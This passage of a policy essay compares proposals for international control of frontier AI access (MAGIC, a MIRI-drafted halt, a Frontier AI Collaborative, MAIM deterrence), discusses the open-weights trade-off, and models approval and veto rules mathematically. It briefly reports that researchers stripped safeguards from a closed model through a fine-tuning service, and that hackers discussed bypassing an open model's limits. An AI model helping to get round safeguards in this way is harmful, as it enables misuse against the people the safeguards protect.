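Hausenloy and colleagues propose a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, with one highly secure laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Like Baruch's Authority, MAGIC would own the dangerous activity itself. Its members would stop everyone else from training models above a set amount of computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Governments would make cloud companies refuse larger training runs and would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that had not joined or did not comply.

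The United States and China might found the consortium with a few supporters, but they would have to promise early on that every country could join. The consortium would limit the research to experts selected for their skill, security record and nationality, who could go to prison for revealing secrets. They would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, look for safer designs, and build more capable systems only after proving the earlier ones safe.

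At first, members would receive scientific results, such as new medicines, but not the models that produced them. The hospital network in the earlier example would therefore probably get a list of repairs long before it got the model that wrote them. The repairs might be enough, and they are safer to share than a model that can find new flaws. But attackers can also use a published repair to work out how to attack anyone who is slow to install it.

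Hausenloy and colleagues don't specify a voting rule or who would decide that a system was safe enough to release. *Taking control* (2023), another proposal for MAGIC, promises "democratic oversight" and would let innovation proceed once world leaders and AI experts had determined that it was safe and beneficial. However, leaders and experts often disagree. If each country had one vote, the many countries without frontier developers could insist on wider access, but the United States or China could block it if both had a veto.

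### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They don't want a joint laboratory to build it either. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards it everywhere, perhaps for decades, under three rules for training new models:

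- Below 10^22 operations, developers need no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing before it starts.
- Above 10^24, nobody may train a model without a special exemption, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

Members would also restrict research into better training methods. They would put every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a small company could not easily break the main rule in secret.

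The agreement aims for worldwide membership, but at first only the United States and China would vote. They would form an Executive Council, and any new decision by the council would need the consent of both. Each could also veto decisions by the technical body that ran the agreement from day to day. The council could invite other countries to join its debates, but they could vote only if it made them members. About four-fifths of the world's people would live under rules their governments could not vote on.

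Most users of existing models would notice little change. Developers could keep running these models and would still choose their customers, subject to their own governments' restrictions. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public, so they would limit only heavy retraining of those models. But members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, and could also bar them from renting chips or using hosted models. The Spanish hospitals' access could then depend on whether Spain had joined.

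This approach depends on existing models being safe enough to leave running, which was easier to believe in November 2025. By the following June, the US government considered Mythos 5 too dangerous to leave open to foreigners, yet Anthropic could keep running it if the agreement took effect now. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem, writing that if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control use as well as training, and by more invasive means. Because their framework concentrates on training, it would leave more of the access problem unsolved the longer governments wait.

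### The Frontier AI Collaborative

Ho and colleagues have nearly the opposite aim. Their Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership of governments and companies, would give poorer societies access to advanced AI. They compare it to Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency's reserve of nuclear fuel. They also mention the Atomic Development Authority, which was meant to hold a dangerous technology.

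The Collaborative would not need to stop anyone else from building AI. Ho and colleagues assign safety standards, and perhaps checks on compliance, to a separate Advanced AI Governance Organization. The two bodies could still help each other, because a country might accept the safety rules in return for access.

Ho and colleagues outline the Collaborative without specifying how it would make decisions. Another of the institutions they model it on, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, divides the votes on its board equally between donors and recipients. If the Collaborative did the same, countries that depended on its AI systems would have far more say than under the MIRI agreement.

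They admit that the Collaborative might not be able to share its most useful models widely, because many of them, such as the hospitals' cyber-defence model, can also do harm. Access is also little use without electricity, a good internet connection and trained staff, so the Collaborative would have to spend money on these too.

| Proposal | Members | Powers | Decision rule | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
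| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Open to all countries | Sole right to develop advanced AI; members stop others' large training runs | None given | Results first; safe systems later |
| MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Open to all countries, with two voting members at first | Limits on training, chips and research | Both voting members must agree; each can veto the technical body | Existing models stay in use; outsiders may lose access |
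| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | Governments and companies | Developing or distributing advanced AI | None given in the outline | Wider access is the main purpose |

### A veto by threat

A powerful state can block a rival's project without using any of these bodies, by threatening to wreck it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction. A rival that builds a vastly more powerful AI may use it to dominate other countries, or may lose control of it, which could destroy them. Those countries therefore have a strong reason to disable the project first, by covert sabotage, cyberattack or even bombing. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try to build such an AI.

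This doesn't require a treaty, which avoids the problem that defeated Baruch. But only states able to carry out such an attack have this veto. Because the veto applies to projects rather than customers, a government could use it to stop a rival from building a model, but hardly to keep one company off a list of trusted partners.

A state that relies on threats also has much less information than one with an agreed veto. Under the MIRI agreement, American and Chinese inspectors would see a developer's code, data and estimate of the computing power before deciding. Under MAIM, a government would have to rely mostly on its spies and satellites. A satellite can find a large data centre but cannot show whether the chips are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. The threat also gives the rival a reason to hide its work.

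Mistakes are also harder to correct. A developer loses time when an inspector wrongly refuses a training run, but can apply again. If a government wrongly destroys a data centre, hospitals that relied on it may lose their service without warning, and the owner's government may retaliate. A dangerous training run is much harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion, so the comparison of MAIM to nuclear deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* does not remove this danger.

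*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. It also expresses doubt that MAIM could stop advances in algorithms and hardware, which would let a rival do the same work with fewer chips, in a facility that is harder to find.

An agreed veto still needs a means of enforcement. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but would let members disrupt a dangerous project if those failed. The main advantage of their version is that the parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a violation.

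### What a worldwide body could verify

Large AI projects are easier to find than most secret weapons programmes. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 advanced chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 the search may become quite difficult. A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. Checking what the chips do is harder. Reliable monitoring devices inside them might take two to five years to develop, so inspectors would need physical access in the meantime.

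MAGIC depends more on trust in its members. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that cloud companies already track the size of training runs, but this tracking would not reveal a government's secret project in its own data centre. They leave members to verify one another's enforcement.

The limits would also become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. They therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, and would let the technical body propose lower limits.

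Inspecting data centres would reveal little about who was using a model. An inspector might confirm that a data centre was running an old model and not training a new one, without learning whether the user was a hospital or a criminal. To control access, a worldwide body would also need developers' records of their customers, which raises harder questions about privacy and trade secrets.

### When the great powers disagree

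Before a treaty exists, disagreement lets the race continue, as it did in 1946. Under the MIRI agreement, disagreement would prolong the halt, because both governments must approve any new decision. This is sensible if the main danger is moving too fast, but a badly chosen limit would be equally hard to change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change some limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

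The agreement also restores the kind of veto Baruch wanted to remove. The technical body can order a developer to pause a training run that shows worrying abilities. But Article III of the draft lets each council member veto the body's decisions, with no exception for orders against its own developers. China and the United States could apparently each overrule an order to pause a run in their own country. Scher and colleagues say that their decision rule reflects geopolitical realities, and they are probably right that neither country would join without a veto.

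They would allow the council to grow. If each new member got the same veto, more of the world would have a voice, but more governments could block a change, as on the Security Council.

It is hard to say how MAGIC would handle a deadlock without knowing its voting rule. The host country would have some power under any rule, because its police could close the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a host like Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

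### Who controls the controllers

If MAGIC succeeded, it would have the only advanced AI in the world. A group that captured its management could use that AI without facing a rival of similar strength, and the secrecy meant to keep out thieves would make the capture harder to notice. Hausenloy and colleagues consider spreading the work across fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, mainly because one laboratory might be slow and short of ideas. Spreading the work would also make a takeover harder, but it would give thieves more places to attack.

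The body in the MIRI agreement would be less worth capturing, since its job would be to stop anyone from having such a system. It would still know where every declared cluster was, and the Executive Council might be able to switch chips off remotely. Governments would also monitor the researchers who could make forbidden advances.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers. They reply that, without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be far worse. This is a good answer if superintelligence is close and its makers could control it. If superintelligence is decades away, the monitoring would start long before the danger it is meant to prevent.

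### The American and Chinese dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to anything like joint control. In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and China calls it the "AI Dialogue". The two governments planned the next exchange for November.

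On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

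Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Public accounts of the summit do not make clear whether the dialogue held its November session. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also used the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to oppose global rules that he said could constrain AI.

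None of the announced topics covers who may use frontier models. The closest is sharing methods for testing models before release, but that gives neither government a say in the other's releases. The US made the important access decision that week on its own. On 16 November its Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

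The incident channel could still make the threatened veto less dangerous. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that it was not a deliberate attack. Technology policy specialist Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The channel might help the governments find out what happened, but it would not help the hospital obtain a model to repair the damage.

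## The view that access should be spread widely instead

Under joint control, someone can still refuse to supply a model. Some people think this power is more dangerous than most of the misuse it prevents, and would publish the weights of capable models so that nobody has that power.

### Why more controllers may not help

A small group that decides who may use the best AI can deny it to its members' competitors and critics, and can use its own superior access to stay in charge. The usual remedy, adding members who will check one another, works only if the members want different things. For example, nine allied governments might readily agree to protect their own companies, whereas the United States and China would rarely agree on which critics to silence.

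Suppose a Brazilian company asks MacAskill's nine-country project for access to its best model, to compete with companies in the founding countries. All nine governments may prefer to refuse, and adding a tenth with the same interests would not help the company. If each member could veto approvals, the company would have to persuade all of them.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, similarly warns that officials could use controls built into chips to watch legitimate research, suppress commercial rivals or deny computing power for political reasons. He still proposes a kind of joint control.

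### The argument of "The Open-Weight Paradox"

Gomes starts from the shortage of computing power. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that anyone can rent), and only 30 of them offer the chips that AI needs. Most countries therefore can't train a frontier model, but they can download a smaller open model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to their own needs, without depending on a foreign supplier.

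He then argues that restricting open models would not remove the demand for them. Users would turn to tools their employers had banned, foreign cloud services, or suppliers outside Western regulation, and auditors would see less of what those users did. As evidence, he cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools.

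This evidence is too weak to support his argument. The smugglers evaded limits on chips, and the employees used public tools against company policy. People do evade bans, but neither case shows how many users of a restricted model would switch to an open one, or whether they would do more harm with it.

Gomes also questions the main reason for keeping weights closed, that anyone who has them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. He points out that researchers did the same to a closed OpenAI model through the company's retraining service, for less than 20 cents. He concludes that restricting weights leaves the underlying weakness in place. But OpenAI can screen retraining requests or shut the service down, and nobody can do either for a model that people have downloaded.

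His remedy is to control the chips rather than the weights. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs and report to an oversight body at intervals, and the most capable models would run only as registered copies. An international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would set the rules and audit compliance. Much of the hardware is still unproven, but the body would plainly be a joint controller, so Gomes adds several safeguards:

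- Several parties would have to authorise any order to slow chips down or revoke a licence.
- The body would record every licence, check and penalty in a log that independent auditors could inspect.
- Sunset clauses would make the rules lapse unless the members renewed them.
- Civil society organisations would have formal seats, access to the logs and the right to challenge decisions before independent reviewers.

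The last of these would help the Brazilian company more than another government's vote would, because people outside the group could see the records and would have somewhere to complain. But Gomes doesn't say whether the civil society seats would carry votes or who would appoint the reviewers. Reviewers appointed by the member governments might share the interests they were supposed to check.

The rule on registered copies is also hard to reconcile with open weights, because if a chip refuses to run an unregistered copy, anyone who downloads the model still needs permission to use it. In practice, Gomes's plan would probably leave ordinary models open and keep a controller for the most capable ones. He accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but thinks they may stop doing so if users have no supervised alternative.

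### Open weights and a governed commons

Publishing a model's weights lets everyone use it but doesn't give them any say in how its developer makes the next one. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains the difference using a debate about shared pasture. In 1968 Garrett Hardin argued that herders who shared a pasture would ruin it, because each gained from adding animals while everyone bore the damage. The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that this was true of open access, where nobody sets rules. Many real pastures and fisheries had lasted for centuries because a defined group of users made and enforced their own rules. She called such a resource a commons.

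Garrido-Merchán applies this to five layers of AI: data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. For each layer, he asks whether a community performs eight functions taken from Ostrom's work, including deciding who belongs, letting users change the rules, monitoring, and settling disputes. Open weights provide access to the model layer, but the developer may still keep the training data secret, own the computing power and decide alone what to build next.

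His clearest example of a model built in common is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, or weights. An open scientific collaboration trained it on a public supercomputer and released it under a licence that sets conditions on its use. By contrast, the planned US National AI Research Resource would pool public computing power, but administrators would decide who could use it and how much, so researchers would gain access without much control.

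Suppose the Spanish hospital network downloads GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It can keep using its copy whatever Z.ai or the US or Chinese government decides. But it can't require Z.ai to train the next version on Spanish medical software, or to publish that version. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-235B in July 2025 but offered Qwen 3.6 Plus the following spring only through its own interface, according to a table of models from the research organisation Epoch AI.

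The hospitals also need machines that can run the models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts Z.ai's next model at 753 billion parameters. At one byte each, these would fill about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than a single chip holds. A hospital without such machines would have to rent them and would then depend on a data-centre company.

The members of a commons depend on the resource, and they may also exclude people or restrict what they do. This makes a commons a form of joint control by users. Garrido-Merchán admits that a commons is hardest to achieve for computing power, which is easy to meter and deny and which a few companies and states already dominate.

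### How far behind open models are

Open models are a real alternative only if they are good enough. Epoch AI's latest overall comparison, published on 29 May 2026, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

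This method favours open models because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the earlier leader in at least 5 per cent of comparisons made by resampling the benchmark results. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months. The true gap may be even larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models.

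The most detailed comparison on cyber tasks is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. In longer simulated attacks on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

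CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which has the newest figure, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

| Test | Published | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall index | 29 May 2026 | The best available each day | 4 months on average; 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
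| AISI, simulated network attacks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | 16 October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The cyber tests differ, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since July. A model that scores well on general benchmarks may also be weaker at hacking. Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on at least one general benchmark, but UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest of them in preliminary cyber tests.

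### What a few months are worth

These figures suggest that restricting a closed model can give defenders a head start of several months but probably can't keep the capability from attackers permanently. Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview in April 2026. With a lag of six to seven months, an open equivalent would follow in October or November. It could take longer, since AISI warns that its results can't be used to predict whether open developers can reproduce so large a jump. The restriction may also lengthen the lag if those developers learn partly by imitating closed models' answers.

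Restricting access for even a few months can be useful. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 over the previous 14 months combined. But once an open model can do the same work, the restriction mostly burdens people who obey the rules, so a controller should check how far open models lag behind before renewing the restriction.

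### A back-up for foreign users

When the US government made Anthropic withdraw its models from foreigners in June 2026, several observers expected foreign users to look for alternatives. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called Chinese models, especially open ones, an attractive back-up for some purposes. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying on a single option. Gartner expected more such interventions and told companies to treat them as an operational risk.

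The European Union had launched a "tech sovereignty" initiative earlier that month to build more of its own data centres and chips. Leicht doubted that this would worry Washington much, because no other country was close to matching American computing power. A back-up can therefore keep a service running without replacing the best American model.

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argued in March that open weights suit governments because no supplier can take them away. That is a good argument for holding a copy, but his claim that open models have reached the frontier conflicts with Epoch AI's measurements. These were also predictions about what users would do, and they don't show how many switched.

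### Why release may favour attackers

AISI points out that developers who publish a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. In AISI's tests, the safeguards on recent open models provided little protection. If Z.ai discovered a year from now that GLM-5.3 was far more useful to criminals than expected, it could publish a safer version but couldn't recall the old one, whereas officials could lift a restriction that proved mistaken.

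Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant as saying that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to bypass GLM-5.2's limits. These discussions show that some hackers already want to use the model, though not that they have used it in an attack.

Published patches also help attackers. Anthropic found that its models could turn patches into working attacks, which makes the delay before users install them more dangerous. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could do the same with Firefox patches that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. An open model can therefore be dangerous even when it is months behind the frontier. The hospitals would be especially exposed if they had to test each update before installing it on medical equipment.

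The same abilities help defenders. Anthropic and Mozilla used Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious, and Mozilla shipped the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Opus 4.6 is closed, but open models can help organisations that are not on any developer's partner list. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites Clément Delangue, who leads Hugging Face, as saying the company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. The risk researcher Henry Papadatos replies that attackers move faster than defenders.

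Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3. It first offered the model through its own servers and held back the weights for about two weeks while vetted partners evaluated the model's safety. This gives a developer a last chance to find a serious problem before it loses control of the model. But two weeks is short for defenders, given that Mozilla's burst of repairs took a month. Z.ai also decided by itself how long to wait.

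### What evidence would decide it

The most useful evidence would come from real attacks. Investigators would need to record which model the attackers used and whether an older open model or a hosted one would have worked as well. If many successful attacks depended on a newly published model, the case for holding back weights would be much stronger, but if older tools would have been enough, the release added little danger.

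Researchers also need to compare how long attackers take to exploit a published repair with how long different organisations take to install it. An average installation time could be misleading, since a browser may update itself overnight while a hospital scanner goes months without the repair. If the slowest organisations are still exposed when an open model catches up with the restricted one, a longer restriction might help them, provided they use the time to install repairs.

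Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosed flaws after Mythos and treats it as a sign that AI is finding flaws at scale. The spike could mean that defenders are clearing a backlog, or that attackers have more published patches to study. To learn which side benefits more, researchers would have to compare the disclosures with data on installed patches and successful break-ins.

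To test Gomes's claim about displacement, researchers could compare the use of open models before and after the June 2026 withdrawal. Download counts wouldn't be enough to show use, because a company may download a back-up and never run it. If legitimate users moved their work to unsupervised models and stayed there, the restriction did lasting harm. If they mostly waited for Anthropic's models to return, Gomes's case would be weaker, though 18 days may be too short to tell.

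The answer may also differ for other dangers. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. Software makers can repair a flaw in the few months before an open model catches up, but that may not be enough time to develop and distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen.

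## How many approvals to require and who may veto

Even if a restriction lasts a few months, its controllers must repeatedly decide whom to exempt. They will sometimes disagree, and the outcome then depends on how many of them must approve. If most or all must approve, they will keep out more dangerous users but also turn away more legitimate ones, such as hospitals. If one or two approvals are enough, they will let in more of both.

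### Wrongful grants and wrongful refusals

Suppose every request is either safe or dangerous, and the controllers are honestly trying to tell which. Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n controllers can approve a request together, and fewer cannot. Each controller is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The group then grants a dangerous request if at least k controllers are wrong about it, which has the probability

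P = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), adding the terms from i = k to i = n.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i controllers out of n, and the rest of the term is the probability that those i are wrong and the others are right. The group refuses a safe request if at least n − k + 1 controllers wrongly object, because fewer than k are left to approve it. The formula for the probability of that mistake is the same, except that the sum starts at n − k + 1.

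If five controllers are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and three must approve, the chance that exactly three are wrong is 10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2, or 0.81 per cent. The chance that four or five are wrong adds about 0.05 percentage points, for a total of 0.86 per cent.

| Approvals required | Dangerous requests granted | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
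| 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If five controllers each judge nine requests in ten correctly and err independently, requiring three approvals makes the group less than a tenth as likely as a single controller to grant a dangerous request or to refuse a safe one. Requiring all five approvals nearly eliminates dangerous grants, but the group then refuses 41 per cent of safe requests.

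The best number of approvals depends on how much more harm a dangerous grant does than a wrongful refusal. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. Going from three approvals to four prevents 0.81 dangerous grants on average and adds about 66 wrongful refusals, which is worthwhile only if a dangerous grant does at least 81 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Going from four to five prevents another 0.045 dangerous grants and adds 295 wrongful refusals, so the harm would have to be at least 6,561 times as great. The difference in harm could be that large for a model that would help someone start a pandemic, but it is unlikely to be for most requests for a tool that repairs software.

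Nobody has measured how often real controllers would be wrong, and they may err more often in one direction. A security agency that is blamed for attacks, but not for hospitals left unrepaired, will probably refuse too many requests. If five such agencies each independently refused 30 per cent of safe requests and all five had to approve, together they would refuse 83 per cent of them.

### When the controllers make the same mistake

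These figures depend heavily on the controllers' mistakes being independent. Five governments that all read the same developer's safety report are not judging independently, because if the report misses a danger, they will probably all miss it.

When controllers share information, requiring more approvals adds very little safety but still keeps out many safe users. Suppose that the controllers follow a shared report on half of all requests, that the report is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and that they judge the other half independently. Under the three-of-five rule, dangerous grants and wrongful refusals each rise from 0.86 to 5.4 per cent. Requiring all five approvals would reduce dangerous grants only to 5.0 per cent and would raise wrongful refusals to 25 per cent.

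Pressure has a similar effect. If one government can make two others vote its way, perhaps because they depend on it for defence, it controls three of the five votes and decides alone, even though the written rule still requires three of five. OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6 at the White House's request suggests that such pressure need not involve an order or a threat.

Controllers may also trade votes. One government might approve a company's request despite having doubts, in return for another government's approval of a different request the following month. The records would show broad agreement on both requests, although each had only one real supporter.

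Controllers can vote somewhat independently if they use different evaluators and submit sealed votes before they discuss a request. They could then talk, correct mistakes and vote again. If they kept both sets of votes, an auditor could see how often a particular member changed everyone else's mind. However, this would take up developers' time, and more outsiders would need deep access to the model.

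### The costs of being outvoted and of failing to agree

So far we have treated a refusal as a judgement about a fact, which can be right or wrong. But a government may refuse the Spanish hospitals because it wants to sell them its own product, and it would not be mistaken about its interests. Buchanan and Tullock (1962) deal with such conflicts in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* by imagining a person who chooses a group's voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up.

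That person faces two costs:

- External costs are the losses the person expects when others take decisions against their interests. These fall as more members must agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because nobody then has to accept a harmful decision.
- Decision costs are the time, effort and bargaining needed to reach agreement. These rise as more members must agree, and rise very steeply near unanimity.

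The steep rise comes from hold-outs. If any three of five members can approve a request, the others can leave out a member who demands too much in return. Under unanimity they need everyone's consent, so each member can try to claim the whole benefit of the agreement in exchange for its own, and the most stubborn does best. The ideal rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, calls decision costs the only rational economic justification for accepting less than unanimity. For access decisions, the risk that controllers are wrong about the facts is another justification. Even without bargaining, five honest controllers would mistakenly refuse 41 per cent of safe requests under unanimity.

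Buchanan and Tullock also argue that the level of agreement required should depend on the decision. People will want near-unanimity when a decision could take away established rights, as when nearly all the neighbours must agree before a city changes the permitted use of a piece of land. They will accept a lower threshold for ordinary public services. On this reasoning, controllers should require many approvals to publish a model's weights, because publication can never be undone, and fewer to add a hospital to a service that the developer can switch off.

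Unanimity removes external costs only for people who have a vote, and the hospitals' patients don't have one. It also protects members only from harm caused by the group's actions. If refusing the hospitals leaves their systems open to attack, a single veto imposes that harm on everyone who wanted to help them. The theory counts such missed agreements among the decision costs, where they are easy to overlook.

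### How extra vetoes make change harder

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before a policy decision can be made. He argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as each becomes more united internally. Political scientists have since applied the idea to subjects from inflation to European Union decision-making, according to *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*.

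Suppose a restricted model has 50 trusted partners, and two governments must both agree to any change. One government's ideal number is 80 and the other's is 120, and each accepts a change only if it brings the number closer to its ideal. The first will accept any number between 50 and 110, and the second any number between 50 and 190, so they can agree on any number between 50 and 110.

Adding a third veto player can narrow this range but never widen it. A government whose ideal is 55 would accept nothing above 60, and one whose ideal is 40 would accept no increase at all. But a government whose ideal is 100 would accept anything up to 150, so its veto would make no difference. Designers of a joint body should therefore worry more about how far apart the veto holders' ideals are than about how many vetoes there are.

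A member government that is divided internally may be open to more kinds of proposal than a united one. For example, if its health ministry wants wider access and its defence ministry wants better safeguards, other countries may find several packages that satisfy a majority of the cabinet.

A veto that blocks too much may not survive. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found that democracies were more likely to weaken or abolish restrictive veto institutions, such as upper houses with an absolute veto, when the make-up of those institutions did not consistently match the government's. This is only indirect evidence about international bodies, where members usually need a country's consent to remove its veto. But frustrated members can leave or do their important business elsewhere.

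### What happens when nobody agrees

Tsebelis takes no position on whether stability is good. That depends on what stays in place without an agreement, which he thinks is better called the "default solution" than the "status quo".

The hospitals have no access when they first apply, so a veto at that stage keeps access restricted. Once they have access with no end date, they keep it by default, so a veto over withdrawal lets use continue even if the model turns out to be dangerous. Requiring unanimity is therefore the most cautious rule for granting access but the most permissive for withdrawing it. If all five controllers must agree to withdraw a model, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing the danger, they will leave a dangerous model running 41 per cent of the time.

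An agreement can change this by letting a single party order an emergency stop, or by making permission lapse unless the controllers renew it. To compare these options with ordinary voting rules, suppose controller A has 40 of 100 votes and four others have 15 each.

| Rule | Who can start access | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All five | All five |
| Weighted voting, with 51 votes required | A and any other, or the other four | The same |
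| Double majority, with 51 votes and three parties required | A and any two others, or the other four | The same |
| Unanimity plus an emergency stop | All five | Any one |
| Unanimity plus lapse unless renewed | All five | Any one, by refusing to renew |

Weighted voting makes it easier to recruit a powerful state that would not join as one vote among many. A double majority requires that state to win support from more of the other members. The Council of the European Union uses a double majority for much of its business, requiring 55 per cent of the member states (15 of 27), representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Neither rule gives A a veto in this example, because the other four can outvote it.

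If any one of the five controllers can order an emergency stop, they will catch almost every danger. But if each wrongly sees a danger 10 per cent of the time, at least one will stop the model in 41 per cent of reviews where it is safe. The agreement could make the stop lapse after a week unless three controllers confirmed it. They would then confirm a stop in only 0.86 per cent of reviews of safe models, and still keep 99 per cent of dangerous models switched off. A week without the model could seriously harm the hospitals, though much less than losing it permanently.

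When permissions lapse unless renewed, the controllers have to review each one again. But if renewals are frequent and the approval rule is strict, deserving users can lose access by mistake. Suppose a deserving hospital network must renew every 90 days, and each of five controllers independently has a 90 per cent chance of approving it each time. If all five must approve, the network has only a 12 per cent chance of getting through four renewals. If three approvals are enough, its chance is 97 per cent. A sensible arrangement might therefore require four approvals to grant access, three to renew it and one to suspend it briefly in an emergency.

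### Votes and voting power

Weighted votes can give a misleading impression of who has influence. Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, proposed measuring power by how often a member's vote is decisive. If members join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, one of them will bring the total up to the quota, the number of votes needed to pass. A member's power is the share of all possible joining orders in which that member reaches the quota.

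Suppose governments A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and the quota is 51.

| Order of joining | Running total | Decisive member |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 99, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 51, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 99, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
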